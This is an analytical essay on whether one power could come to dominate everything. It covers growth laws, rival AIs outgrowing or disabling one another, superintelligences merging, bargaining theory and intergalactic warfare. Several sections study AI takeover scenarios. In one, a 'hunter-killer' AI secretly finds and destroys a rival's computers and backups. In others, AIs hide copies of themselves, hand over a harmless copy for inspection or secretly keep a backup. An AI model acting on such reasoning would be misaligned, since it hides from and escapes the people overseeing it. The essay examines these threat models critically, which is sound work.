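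The word "eventually" makes the hypothesis more likely to be true, because even a small chance per century adds up. Suppose that a singleton has a 1 percent chance of forming in any century and, once formed, lasts forever. The chance that one exists is then 63 percent after 10,000 years and more than 99 percent after 50,000. But this calculation assumes that the chance per century stays the same. If civilizations settle too far apart to control one another, or build defenses that nobody can break, the chance could fall to almost nothing, and a divided world would then be as permanent as a singleton.

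### Three laws of growth

Whether a leader can outgrow its rivals depends on how its growth rate changes with its size. Let x be the size of a superintelligence, measured by its resources or output, and suppose that

dx/dt = kx^q

*Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* (2013) applies this equation to self-copying molecules. If q is less than 1, returns diminish and the result is "survival of everybody". If q is 1, growth is proportional to size and the fittest survive. If q is more than 1, returns increase and whatever is already plentiful wins, which is called "survival of the common".

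The ratio between a leader of size x and a laggard of size y, with the same k, changes according to

d/dt ln(x/y) = k(x^(q−1) − y^(q−1))

The right side is negative when q is below 1, zero when q is 1, and positive when q is above 1. For rivals that start at 2 to 1, the results are:

| Growth law | Ratio when the leader has grown 5-fold | Ratio when the leader has grown 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the square root of size (q = 1/2) | 1.3 to 1 | 1.06 to 1 |
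| Proportional to size (q = 1) | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Proportional to size squared (q = 2) | 6 to 1 | 101 to 1 |

The last row comes from the solution for q = 2, which is

x = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t)

If the leader starts at 2 and the laggard at 1, the leader reaches 10 when kt is 0.4. By then the laggard has grown to 1/0.6, or about 1.67, so the leader is six times larger. When kt reaches 0.5, the leader becomes infinitely large under the formula, while the laggard has only doubled. Nothing real grows to infinity, but the leader could gain an overwhelming advantage long before physical limits slow it down.

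The growth law also affects what kind of mind wins. Under proportional growth, a rival half the leader's size that grows 1 percentage point a year faster catches up in about 70 years, so the fastest grower eventually wins. When q is 2, the winner is the mind with the larger product of k and starting size. A rival half the leader's size would then need a k more than twice as large to win, so a mind with a head start could beat one that is better at growing.

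Expansion through space has diminishing returns. A civilization that spreads outward at a constant speed adds territory in proportion to its surface area, which gives q = 2/3. If two such civilizations start with a size ratio of 2 to 1 and haven't run into each other, the ratio will fall to about 1.5 to 1 by the time the larger has grown fivefold. A small lead is therefore more likely to become decisive while the rivals still share a planet or a solar system.

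### Could one power outgrow all the others?

The case for increasing returns is that advanced AI would turn output into labor. A country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that growth would then keep speeding up, though it notes that most economists don't expect growth to accelerate much.

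The 2026 essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* is more doubtful about runaway self-improvement. Its main evidence is that each gain in AI systems has needed a larger increase in computing power and data than the last, which suggests diminishing returns. Training a successor also took three to six months, and building more chips and power stations takes longer. The essay leans only weakly against a runaway, because a mind that could rewrite itself without a new training run might improve much faster.

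One rival can gain a large lead even without increasing returns. If two rivals follow the same exponential path but one starts six months earlier, the ratio of their sizes depends on how often they double. The leader is always four times larger if they double every three months, but about 67 million times larger if they double every week. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* therefore compares the doubling time with the head start, which must be much longer for the leader to get far ahead.

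Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States has about a quarter of world output. If all the other countries traded freely among themselves, they would form a single economy three times larger, and increasing returns would favor them. Forethought concludes that a country or trading bloc must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. It thinks the leader in AI could reach that share, since Britain's share grew about eightfold during the industrial revolution. The leader would then have to cut back trade with the others, at some short-term cost, or bargain for terms that preserved its lead.

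Copying is a bigger obstacle. The leader has to make discoveries, while everyone else can imitate them, take apart the leader's products, or steal its designs. Japan, South Korea and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting existing technology. Forethought thinks that a leader would need a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying, and that the leader's own companies would resist because they would lose sales.

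But copying isn't automatic. According to the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, income per person was about five times higher in Britain than in Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times higher today. Copying could also become harder. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying would drop sharply once AI systems replaced the human staff who know the secrets. Even a small nation with a long enough head start might then outgrow everyone else, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

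A bloc that could outgrow the rest might also fear setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this might prefer never to start. Forethought thinks that a shared ideology or binding commitments could reassure them, and that the problem doesn't arise for a single country whose government can stop its regions from breaking away.

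Even a successful leader will eventually reach the limits of technology, and its rivals can then catch up. To make its advantage permanent, it has to take resources while still ahead. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so whoever claimed most of the rest would stay dominant even after everyone had equally good machines. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take nearly all of the solar system or only 60 percent of it. If it took only 60 percent, the race for space would preserve an existing imbalance without creating a singleton.

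### How long does the leader have?

Outgrowing takes time, and the leader might instead disable its rivals while it is ahead. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein model this in *The Polarity Problem*. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define an attack as any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defense ready. In their simplest model, one power results if

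attack time < lag + defense time

Here the lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. The model assumes that both AIs need the same amount of time to become capable of attacking or defending, so that time cancels out.

Suppose the second AI is 60 days behind the first, an attack takes 6 days to prepare, and a defense takes 3. The first AI can attack on day 6, but the second has no defense until day 63. If the second AI is instead 15 days behind and an attack takes 30 days, the defense is ready on day 18 and both AIs survive. With modest uncertainty about the three times, the modeled chance of ending up with a single power is nearly 100 percent in the first case and about 0.3 percent in the second.

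It is hard to know which case is closer to the truth. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think the lag may exceed the attack time and that attacks may be quicker to prepare than defenses. In computer security, an attacker who finds one flaw can use it unless the defender has already fixed it. But a defender with enough resources can find nearly all the flaws, which shifts the advantage to defense. Lags also tend to be shorter when there are more competitors.

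A leader that can attack might still choose not to. In a more detailed version of the model, the leader compares the expected value of attacking with that of leaving its rival alone. Suppose that victory is worth 100 to it, peace 60 and a failed attack 50. It should attack if its chance of success is above 20 percent. If a failed attack would leave it with nothing, it should attack only if that chance is above 60 percent. The risk of retaliation or of losing valuable trade can therefore keep several powers in existence even when an attack would probably work.

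The balance shifts further toward defense if an AI doesn't know whether it is the leader, or if it has many rivals. An AI that wrongly believes it is ahead may be destroyed while preparing its attack. An AI that must defeat ten rivals, with an independent 90 percent chance against each, has only a 35 percent chance of defeating them all.

The model covers the first contest between newly built AIs. It doesn't show that a defense which works once will keep working for billions of years, or that the survivors will choose to stay separate.

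### Merging instead of trading

Powers that can't safely attack one another might still merge by agreement. In 2008 the computer engineer Wei Dai compared two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each has information the other lacks. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the new company has to make sure that its managers and employees serve its interests, which can be expensive.

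Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, argued that AIs could avoid this second burden as well. They would jointly design a third AI to pursue an agreed combination of their goals, watch each other build it, and hand it everything they own. Checking a new mind as it is built seems easier than checking what an existing one is actually running. Once built, the successor would want to carry out the agreement, so nobody would have to keep supervising it. Dai suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton for this reason.

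Minds that can't merge could instead rewrite themselves to share a goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to check the result. Dai noticed that this might stop just short of a singleton, because there is no third party when only two groups are left.

Rival superintelligences could merge even if one is stronger. LessWrong's *Values handshakes* quotes an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants thumbtacks. Both know that the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, so they replace themselves with a single AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. This could be better for both than dividing the universe, because the new AI can use each material for whichever product it suits best. It can also deal with any third party as a single agent.

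### Why a weighted sum of goals isn't enough

The obvious way to combine two goals is to give each a weight and maximize the total. Let x be the share of matter that becomes paperclips, and suppose that each AI values its own product in direct proportion to the amount. If the paperclip goal has weight w, the new AI maximizes

wx + (1 − w)(1 − x) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)x

If w is 0.51, this is largest when x is 1, so all the matter becomes paperclips. If w is 0.49, it is largest when x is 0, so there are no paperclips. The AI has no preference only when w is exactly 0.5, and then it values making only paperclips the same as making half of each. Weights of 60 and 40 would therefore produce only paperclips, rather than Alexander's 60-40 mix.

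If one product is easier to make, the balancing weight changes, but there is still only one such weight. The thumbtack maker would never agree to a merger that was almost certain to ignore its goal. The partners therefore need to write a fixed split into the new mind's goal, or hold a lottery to decide which goal it will pursue. If the thumbtack maker values thumbtacks exactly in proportion to their quantity, it values a 40 percent chance of getting everything as much as a guaranteed 40 percent share.

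Dai found a related problem later in 2008. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, one AI wants at least 60 percent of the accessible universe to be paperclips, and another wants at least 60 percent to be staples. Neither values a smaller share, so an even split would be useless to both. A fair lottery would give each of them close to a 50 percent chance of success. But a merged AI that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities can never strictly prefer a lottery to both of its possible results. It would pursue whichever goal was easier, so the AI with the harder goal would refuse to merge. Dai concluded that AIs might agree to create a successor that is irrational under standard decision theory.

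The two AIs could avoid this by holding the lottery themselves and then building a successor with the winning goal. Both would have to give up control of their resources before the draw, because otherwise the loser would have a strong reason to back out.

The problem is much less severe if each AI values additional amounts less as it gets more. If value grows as the square root of quantity, for example, weights of 60 and 40 lead to a split of about 69 to 31, and a small change in the weights changes the split only slightly.

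Different beliefs can also prevent a merger. In Dai's second example, two AIs find a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 units to each of them. Trying a combination uses up 2 units. Each AI is 90 percent sure it knows the right combination, but they disagree about what it is. On its own, each would try its combination, because it expects to get 2.7 units for the 2 it uses up. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 percent chance. It would expect only 1.35 units from trying either one, so it would leave the safe closed. Both AIs would therefore refuse to merge on those terms.

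### Why rational rivals would rather bargain than fight

Merging is only one kind of peaceful agreement. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave a general reason why rational rivals should prefer some agreement to war. War destroys things, so however it ends, both sides would have done better to agree on the same result without fighting.

Suppose that A and B are competing for a prize worth 100, that A would have a 90 percent chance of winning a war, and that the war would cost each side 5. A's expected gain from fighting is 90 − 5, or 85. B's is 10 − 5, or 5, so B prefers any split that leaves it more than 5. Every split that gives A between 85 and 95 is therefore better for both than war. In general, if p is A's chance of winning and the costs are c_A and c_B, all measured as fractions of the prize, the range is

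p − c_A to p + c_B

The argument assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that they can divide the prize. If they can't divide it, they can hold a lottery. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts and avoid wars.

Wars still happen, and Fearon traces them to two main problems. The first is private information, which each side has reasons to hide or exaggerate. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at 50 percent if it attacked immediately. With the numbers above, a side that believed it had a 90 percent chance would demand at least 85, and a side that believed it had a 50 percent chance would demand at least 45. No split of 100 could satisfy both. Japan couldn't prove its strength without revealing its plans, and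 revealing them would have made them less likely to work.

AIs might be better at solving this problem because they could let others inspect their programs. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that can disclose private information only if certain conditions are met. For example, B could commit to giving A a larger share if A revealed a real military advantage. A could then prove its strength without losing the benefit. But A would reveal something just by asking for such a deal.

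The second problem is commitment. If A accepts 90 and uses its new resources to raise its chance of winning a later war to 99 percent, B would expect to lose 4 by fighting, so A could demand everything. If B foresees this, it may prefer to fight now, while war is still worth 5 to it. A lottery has the same weakness. If A loses a draw in which it had a 90 percent chance, it can still start a war that it has a 90 percent chance of winning. If A always did so, B would keep the prize only 1 percent of the time overall.

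Powell (2006) argues that preventive wars, first strikes and fights over strategically valuable territory all result from large, rapid shifts in power. A race to build superintelligence could produce such a shift. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* warns that the first country to succeed might gain a decisive advantage, which would make promises it made beforehand hard to trust.

Merging would solve the commitment problem more thoroughly than a treaty, because neither party would exist afterward to break the agreement. But the rivals would have to finish merging before power shifted too far, and they would need a safe way to hand over their resources.

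### What could prevent a merger?

Dai's proposal is easiest to carry out if each AI has an explicit goal that someone can copy into a new program. Today's AI systems are neural networks, whose aims, if they have any, are spread through billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. Two such systems could still negotiate the design of a successor, much as people write a constitution without first listing everything they value. But they would have to predict how the successor would behave in situations they had not imagined, and each would risk giving up its independence to a successor that misunderstood its values. Minds with simple, readable goals could merge more easily, so competition might favor them over minds with more complex values.

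An AI could fake proof of its good faith. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that AIs could let each other inspect copies of themselves, but an AI might hand over a harmless copy and keep the real one hidden. Building the successor together avoids this problem because both sides can watch its construction, but it doesn't show whether each has surrendered everything. An AI that secretly kept a factory or a backup of itself could return later as a rival. An AI might also rewrite itself before the negotiations to want more than it used to, and then pass an honest inspection of its current goals.

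Bargaining also rewards threats. In the example above, A would accept no less than 85. If B built a weapon that raised A's expected losses from war from 5 to 30, A would accept as little as 60. The most B could get would rise from 15 to 40, even if it never used the weapon. Rivals that expect to merge according to their strength therefore have a reason to build such weapons before they merge. They could agree to ignore threats made only to improve a bargaining position, but they would need to distinguish these from ordinary military strength, and nobody has found a generally accepted way to do that. An AI that committed too early to ignoring threats might also meet one that had already committed to carrying them out.

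A superintelligence might solve these problems, and the gains from merging could be enormous. But the ability to coordinate may improve only gradually. AIs that coordinate slightly better than humans might make more reliable contracts and form larger organizations without becoming a single mind. Laws and trade could then bring most of the benefits of merging at lower risk, and giving up independence might never be worth it. This would slow the formation of a singleton and could prevent it.

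### The case for striking first

An essayist who writes as A. Nobody argues that cooperation among superintelligences would collapse. Even if most preferred peace, a single "hunter-killer" designed to destroy the others would be enough to end it. Since every AI would know that such an attacker might exist, the safest choice for each would be to strike first. The attacker would secretly locate its rival's computers and backups and destroy them all at once. Humans might notice only that an advanced AI system had mysteriously stopped working.

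Fearon's theory provides a way to test this. He compares the problem to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each like best to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because a dead gunslinger can't punish anyone. Let p_f be A's chance of winning if it strikes first, and p_s its chance if B does. No peaceful split can hold without outside enforcement if

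p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B

If each side would lose the equivalent of 5 percent of the prize by fighting, peace can hold only if striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points. If A wins 93 percent of the time when it strikes first and 87 percent when it strikes second, peace can hold as long as A gets between 88 and 92 percent of the prize. If those chances are 97 and 80 percent, A will attack unless it gets at least 92 percent, and B will attack unless A accepts 85 percent or less. No split then prevents an attack, although both sides would still prefer many splits to war.

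A. Nobody's argument therefore holds only if a surprise attack brings a large advantage and war causes small losses. Backups in distant places reduce the advantage because a victim that survives can strike back, which also increases the attacker's losses. If each side's losses from war equaled 30 percent of the prize's value, striking first would have to raise the chance of winning by more than 60 percentage points to make peace impossible.

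The essay says that hidden copies would be a problem, but that the attacker would wait until it had found them all. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, waiting lengthens the attack time, which gives the other side longer to prepare a defense. The attacker could also never be sure that it had found every copy. According to the essay, a victor would hunt down survivors over time. That is plausible if the victor controls everything they could use to rebuild, but it would no longer be the quick and silent war the essay describes.

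One aggressor also doesn't make it rational for everyone else to attack. A possible hunter-killer is a good reason to build defenses, make backups and form alliances. Attacking a peaceful neighbor uses up resources, removes a possible ally and identifies the attacker as a danger to all the others. A. Nobody compares the situation to the spread of nuclear weapons, but in that case states armed themselves out of fear, and none has yet used nuclear weapons to destroy a nuclear-armed rival.

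Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been large enough to cause a war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about that advantage, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks this advantage more often makes war more likely by narrowing the range of possible agreements, which makes other disputes harder to settle.

Human states are an imperfect guide to how rival superintelligences would act, because no state has ever been able to delete another in seconds. The case for striking first is strongest soon after the first superintelligence appears, when its rivals may be months behind and may run in a few data centers whose locations it knows. The case weakens once several superintelligences have survived long enough to hide copies of themselves in many places.

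## Could one galaxy-wide civilization conquer another?

Even if one power came to rule the whole Milky Way, another might rule Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge analyzes a war between them. He assumes that each side can use most of its galaxy's matter and energy, that their resources are equal to within a factor of ten, that both have invented everything worth inventing, and that nothing travels faster than light. Millidge, who stresses that he isn't a physicist, concludes that such a war would be defense-dominant, meaning that attacking would take far more resources than defending.

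### Lasers

Millidge expects each side to surround its stars with Dyson spheres, swarms of collectors that capture a star's whole output. An attacker could power lasers with its spheres. Intergalactic space is almost empty, so nearly all the light would reach the target. He imagines many stars sending a combined 10³⁵ watts into a region a few hundred kilometers wide. That is the output of about 260 million Suns, but only around 1 percent of a large galaxy's starlight. The victim would have no warning, because nothing travels faster than light.

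Two of his figures are wrong. He thinks that laser arrays thousands of kilometers wide would be enough. But diffraction makes every beam spread, and the width of the spot it makes is roughly

s ≈ λL / D

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the array. With a wavelength of one micron, a 300-kilometer spot in the other galaxy needs an array about 80 million kilometers wide, or half the distance from Earth to the Sun. Millidge's own figure for telescopes, which diffraction limits in the same way, implies an array of similar size. He also estimates that the laser could vaporize Earth in 10 microseconds. The energy needed to break up the planet is about 2.2 × 10³² joules, so 10³⁵ watts would take about two milliseconds.

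With either correction, a planet on a predictable orbit would still be destroyed. The larger array would fit on a Dyson sphere the size of Earth's orbit, although its emitters would have to cover nearly the whole width and stay aligned to a fraction of a micron. An array only 5,000 kilometers wide would make a spot more than three times as wide as the Sun, so Earth would intercept seven millionths of the power. If Earth absorbed all the power it intercepted, it would still break up in about five minutes.

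*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) concludes that lasers are ineffective between galaxies, but it overestimates the width of the spot from a one-kilometer array by a factor of 1,000 and so underestimates the beam's intensity by a factor of a million. Its case against using the natural jets of giant black holes is sounder. A jet from Andromeda that spread by one degree would be about 44,000 light-years wide when it reached the Milky Way, and even a 10³⁷-watt jet would be less than a ten-millionth as intense as sunlight on Earth.

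The real weakness of an intergalactic laser is its aim. The attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably enough for that, and so does the black hole at a galaxy's center. A habitat with engines does not. Suppose that it changes its speed by one meter per second, slower than a walk, just after the attacker's last view of it. If nothing else disturbs its path, the beam misses by a distance that grows with the delay:

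| Distance to the target | Delay between last view and impact | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Earth to the Moon | 2.6 seconds | 2.6 meters |
| Earth to Mars, at 12 light-minutes | 24 minutes | 1.4 kilometers |
| The nearest star | 8.5 years | 270,000 kilometers |
| Across the Milky Way | 200,000 years | 6 billion kilometers |
| The Milky Way to Andromeda | 5 million years | 160 billion kilometers |

An attacker that could hit a thousand spots a second, each 300 kilometers wide, would need about 35 million years to cover a circle with a radius of 160 billion kilometers.

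The attacker could instead widen the beam to cover the whole circle the habitat could have reached. Spread over that circle, 10³⁵ watts would be more than 900 times as intense as sunlight on Earth, which is enough to melt steel and far more than the mild warmth Millidge expects. To survive, the habitat therefore needs to move farther. If it can change its speed by 30 meters per second, a beam wide enough to be sure of hitting it is no stronger than sunlight. If it can change its speed by one kilometer per second, the beam is about a thousand times weaker than that.

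The attacker could also sweep the entire galaxy instead of aiming at individual habitats. Boiling away a meter of ice takes about 3 × 10⁹ joules per square meter, so delivering that much energy across the Milky Way's whole disk would take about 2 × 10⁵¹ joules. One pass would last about 600 million years at 10³⁵ watts, or 6 million years if the attacker used all its starlight. In that time, survivors could cross their galaxy and rebuild many times over. Dispersal works against lasers, but partly because the sweep is so slow, and the habitats need thick shields as well as room to move.

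Millidge also suggests hiding important machinery behind black holes. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of his essay, objects that black holes bend passing light inward and concentrate it behind them. An attacker could therefore aim around the edge of the hole and hit the machinery. The critique is right about this, though its figure for the laser array is more than 1,000 times too large.

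### Projectiles that can steer

To hit a target that moves unpredictably, an attacker needs a weapon that can search for it. Millidge's second weapon is a projectile with sensors and small engines, launched at 90 percent of the speed of light or more. At 90 percent, each kilogram carries as much energy as a 28-megaton bomb. The projectile could survey the enemy galaxy during the last tens of thousands of years of its flight, choose a target and keep correcting its course until it hit.

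But the light from its launch would arrive first. If the defender saw the launch, its warning time would be

L/v − L/c

where v is the projectile's speed. This comes to 278,000 years at 90 percent of the speed of light and 25,000 years at 99 percent. The faster projectile needs about five times as much energy per kilogram, so an attacker can cut the warning by a factor of 11 fairly cheaply.

The defender might well miss the launch amid other activity in the attacker's galaxy, and a cold, dark projectile would be hard to see on the way. Millidge proposes that the defender extend a network of sensors far outside its galaxy and place clouds of dust along the likely routes, where collisions would make a projectile glow. He thinks this contest favors the defender but doesn't consider it certain.

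Once defenders detect a projectile, they can make it miss instead of destroying it. A laser can blind its sensors and burn off some of its surface, which pushes it sideways. Space is so empty that a projectile that misses its target will almost certainly hit nothing else. The anonymous critique argues that pushing a projectile off course is harder than Millidge suggests. It estimates that deflecting a million-tonne projectile spotted one light-hour away would take about 10²⁰ joules.

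The critique makes deflection look easier than it is. By the time the defender sees the projectile, it has covered nine tenths of that light-hour and is 400 seconds from impact. The defender's laser pulse needs about half of that time to reach it. The push therefore has to be some 20 times stronger, which raises the energy required to a few times 10²¹ joules. But the projectile carries about 10²⁶ joules, so deflecting it still takes less than a ten-thousandth of the energy needed to launch it.

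Millidge expects attackers to respond with projectiles that break into swarms shortly before they arrive. Even a one-gram fragment would hit with the energy of 28 kilotons of TNT, roughly twice that of the Hiroshima bomb. Fragments that small could hardly carry sensors and engines, though, so they couldn't follow a moving target if the projectile split early. If it split late, one laser might stop them all.

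### Invasion fleets

To take over a galaxy, rather than just destroy the civilization there, an attacker has to get something there intact, so its ships must slow down. If a ship carries fuel for braking, and its exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light, about the best that fusion could achieve, it needs roughly 240 kilograms of fuel per kilogram of ship to stop from half the speed of light, and 2.5 million kilograms to stop from 90 percent. A magnetic sail, which brakes by dragging on the thin gas in space, wouldn't need this fuel. But with either method, the ship gives off an enormous amount of energy that the defenders can see, for what Millidge estimates could be thousands of years. It then faces an enemy with all its industry close by, while its reinforcements are millions of years away.

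Millidge therefore expects invasion to come last. The attacker would first spend millions of years mapping its target. It would time its lasers and projectiles to arrive together, and keep firing for millions of years more without knowing the results, because news of the first strike would take 2.5 million years to come back. Once it thought the defenses were weak enough, it would send small self-replicating probes to settle in the wreckage, multiply and build lasers. Those lasers could fire with a delay of centuries instead of millions of years.

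The defender would need to find such probes before they multiplied. Lukas, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks an advanced civilization could probably do this and doubts that self-replicating machines could end one.

### Does the conclusion survive?

A prepared civilization could survive everything on Millidge's list if attacked by an equal from another galaxy. It could scatter its people and machines among billions of shielded, moving habitats, and keep spare factories and hidden weapons for striking back.

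His economic argument is weaker. He thinks the attacker would use more energy in the war than it could gain, so even a machine that wanted only paperclips would do better to stay at home. But fusing the hydrogen in a galaxy like the Milky Way would release roughly 5 × 10⁵⁵ joules, and one laser sweep of the whole disk would take less than a ten-thousandth of that. The machine would do better to stay at home because the attack would probably fail, not because it would use more energy than it could gain.

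The assumption of equal strength therefore matters a great deal. The anonymous critique even calls the argument circular, because Millidge starts with evenly matched sides. A civilization that had already filled a thousand galaxies could sweep the Milky Way in about 6,000 years if it used all their starlight. News of the attack would not have crossed the galaxy by then, so most defenders would have no chance to react. They could still survive behind thicker shields, since a hundred meters of ice would make the sweep take a hundred times longer, but defense has much less of an advantage against an attacker this large.

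Millidge himself makes several exceptions. A surprise attack could cripple a young civilization that still kept most of its industry around stars. Even a cautious civilization would also need a long time to become a hard target. Dismantling a star like the Sun takes about as much energy as the star radiates in 25 million years, so much of the civilization's fuel would have to remain visible in the meantime.

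Humanity is far more exposed than a galaxy-wide civilization would be. Millidge argues that distant telescopes could have detected life on Earth for hundreds of millions of years, so our survival is some evidence that no hostile galaxy-wide civilization is nearby. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if such a civilization had destroyed Earth, nobody would be here to notice.

Another exception is an attacker that doesn't care how much it loses by fighting. For example, it might hate its neighbor's ideology and bombard that neighbor forever. The defenders would probably survive, but they would be permanently worse off because they could never safely gather in one place again.

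The last exception is distance. Within a single galaxy, anyone aiming a laser would be using information that was years or centuries old, and Millidge thinks defense would have only a small advantage.

### War at different scales

The futurist Anders Sandberg also thinks that distance usually protects the defender, but in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours he concluded that war looks unlikely at some scales and not at others. In orbit around Earth, everything is close together, so missiles, lasers and debris are very dangerous. Mars is much safer, because a missile takes months to get there and its target can move. But once civilizations can travel easily between stars, every solar system is within reach, and Sandberg thinks hostile groups would find it hard to share one. Across a galaxy, wars might again take too long to organize. At the largest scales, the expansion of the universe carries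 civilizations apart.

His interviewer recalled an argument by the essayist Gwern that someone could secretly plan an attack and then fling an asteroid at a planet too fast for anyone to react. In *Colder War*, Gwern compares conventional war to sparring, in which fighters survive many blows, and nuclear war to a duel with handguns. War between planets might be more like the duel.

Sandberg accepted that planets are vulnerable but thought a habitat could escape by being 100 meters from where the attacker expected it. He had calculated that a Dyson sphere could boil planets many light-years away, but an attacker using one would not know where to aim at a spacecraft that moved at random.

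### Does the first to settle a galaxy keep it?

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, returned to the subject in a June 2026 video based on Millidge's essay. He argues that if mature civilizations are so hard to dislodge, each galaxy will probably stay with whoever settled it first. A land grab lasting a few million years would then decide who owns nearly everything for the rest of time. Wiblin concludes that what humanity does in the next few centuries could have permanent effects, and that whether those effects are good depends on how our values compare with those of the civilization that would otherwise take our place.

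His argument requires the first settlers to be well established before anyone else arrives, and they usually would be. If two civilizations expand toward each other, each at 80 percent of the speed of light, a galaxy only 400,000 light-years from the line where they will meet gets its first settlers a million years before the others arrive. At that speed, settlers could cross a galaxy the size of the Milky Way in about 125,000 years. Neighboring large galaxies are often millions of light-years apart, so both sides would arrive at nearly the same time in only a small share of the galaxies along the border.

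Rivals from the same planet, by contrast, would start settling the same galaxy at almost the same time, at distances where attack and defense are nearly balanced. Millidge expects short wars early in a galaxy's history to decide these rivalries. The galaxies in the patchwork could therefore be at peace with one another even if many of them had early internal wars. Wiblin's argument also assumes that each galaxy has a single owner, although a message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way.

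### Unknown technology and subversion

Millidge says that if wormholes or faster-than-light travel are possible, "all bets are off". A wormhole would let an attacker send reinforcements instantly, but it might let defenders do the same, so it's hard to say which side would benefit. His analysis is also limited to weapons that people can already imagine, even though he assumes that both sides have had millions of years to invent others. He acknowledges this in a footnote, where he also sets aside alliances, espionage, hacking and persuasion.

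Sandberg thinks computer viruses and clever ideas might be the most dangerous weapons. He describes a trade-off between information and energy. Someone who knows exactly what you believe can win you over with a letter. With less information they would have to shoot you, and with less still they would have to blow up the whole area. A message travels at the speed of light and takes almost no energy to send, and the sender doesn't need to know exactly where its readers are.

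Millidge expects advanced civilizations to resist hacking, because the mathematics of encryption strongly favors the defender when both sides are evenly matched. He also assumes a unified civilization that constantly corrects errors in its own thinking. But encryption doesn't stop anyone from acting on a persuasive argument, and in a civilization of billions of separate habitats, such an argument could persuade any one of them. Defenders could refuse to read messages from outside, but they would still have to watch the sky for attacks.

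Espionage could also undo the protection of random movement. If habitats calculate their movements from a secret key, a spy who sent that key to Andromeda would let the attacker predict where the habitats would be millions of years later. Habitats could prevent this by basing their movements on truly random events, but then they would have to keep telling one another where they were going.

### Weapons that destroy everyone

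Some weapons could leave their victims no chance to defend themselves. The usual example is vacuum decay, whose expanding bubble would destroy everything it reached. Such a weapon would be useless for conquest, but a fanatic might use it or a careless experimenter might set it off. Sandberg calls it a local problem because the expansion of the universe would stop the bubble from reaching everything, but it could still reach nearly everything inside the cosmic horizon.

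Nobody knows whether such a weapon is possible. Experts surveyed in *Vacuum Decay* gave, on average, a 46 percent chance that empty space could decay and, if it could, a 19 percent chance that sufficiently advanced technology could trigger it. Multiplying the two gives about 9 percent, but a slim majority thought the chance of triggering decay was negligible, while a substantial minority thought it was high. *Destroying the universe* gives about a 90 percent chance that empty space can decay but considers it probably impossible to trigger deliberately, even for a galaxy-wide civilization.

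If it is possible, settling more places makes everyone less safe. Suppose that N independent solar systems each have a probability p of starting a catastrophe in any century. The chance that all of them avoid it for T centuries is

(1 − p)^(NT) ≈ e^(−pNT)

If each of 100 billion systems has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of catastrophe per century, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a million years is 63 percent. Adding settlements raises this risk, even though it leaves more survivors after an ordinary disaster.

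If any one of 100 billion societies could destroy all the others, and nobody could stop the destruction once it began, the only protection would be to prevent every society from starting it. That would take surveillance everywhere and the power to intervene, which is the argument for a galaxy-wide government. Such a government would be a singleton, at least within its galaxy, but it might only need to watch for a few forbidden experiments.

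The argument depends heavily on how hard the weapon is to build. If building it takes the energy of a million stars, the government only needs to watch the few powers that control that many, but if a single solar system is enough, the government has to watch everyone. The calculation also assumes that the risks are independent and never fall to zero. If every settlement ran on copies of the same careful AI system, adding more settlements might hardly increase the danger, although a flaw in that system would affect them all.

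Lukas is fairly optimistic because he expects interstellar settlement to be slow and difficult enough that very capable AI will come first and have plenty of time to find solutions, if people manage to align it with their goals. AI monitors could travel with the settlers and stop them doing anything catastrophic. He also rejects the idea that advanced technology could produce anything the laws of physics allow. For example, physicists can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could build one because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms of matter.

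Others think we shouldn't settle space at all. In Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*, the philosopher Émile Torres draws on the political scientist Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies* and questions whether the lives of future settlers would be worth living. Sandberg mentions papers that recommend staying on Earth because colonies would fear attack and strike first. He disagrees because colonies that can move are hard to hit. But moving offers little protection against a weapon that destroys everything in its path, so he doesn't answer the case for government.

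If defense is dominant, such a government would have to be established before settlement begins. A civilization that has spread through its galaxy and hidden its habitats is nearly impossible to conquer, so nobody could force it to accept inspections later. The first settlers would have to take the rules and the means of enforcing them along. Even a perfect government of the Milky Way would have no control over an independent civilization in Andromeda, which could start a bubble that destroyed both civilizations.

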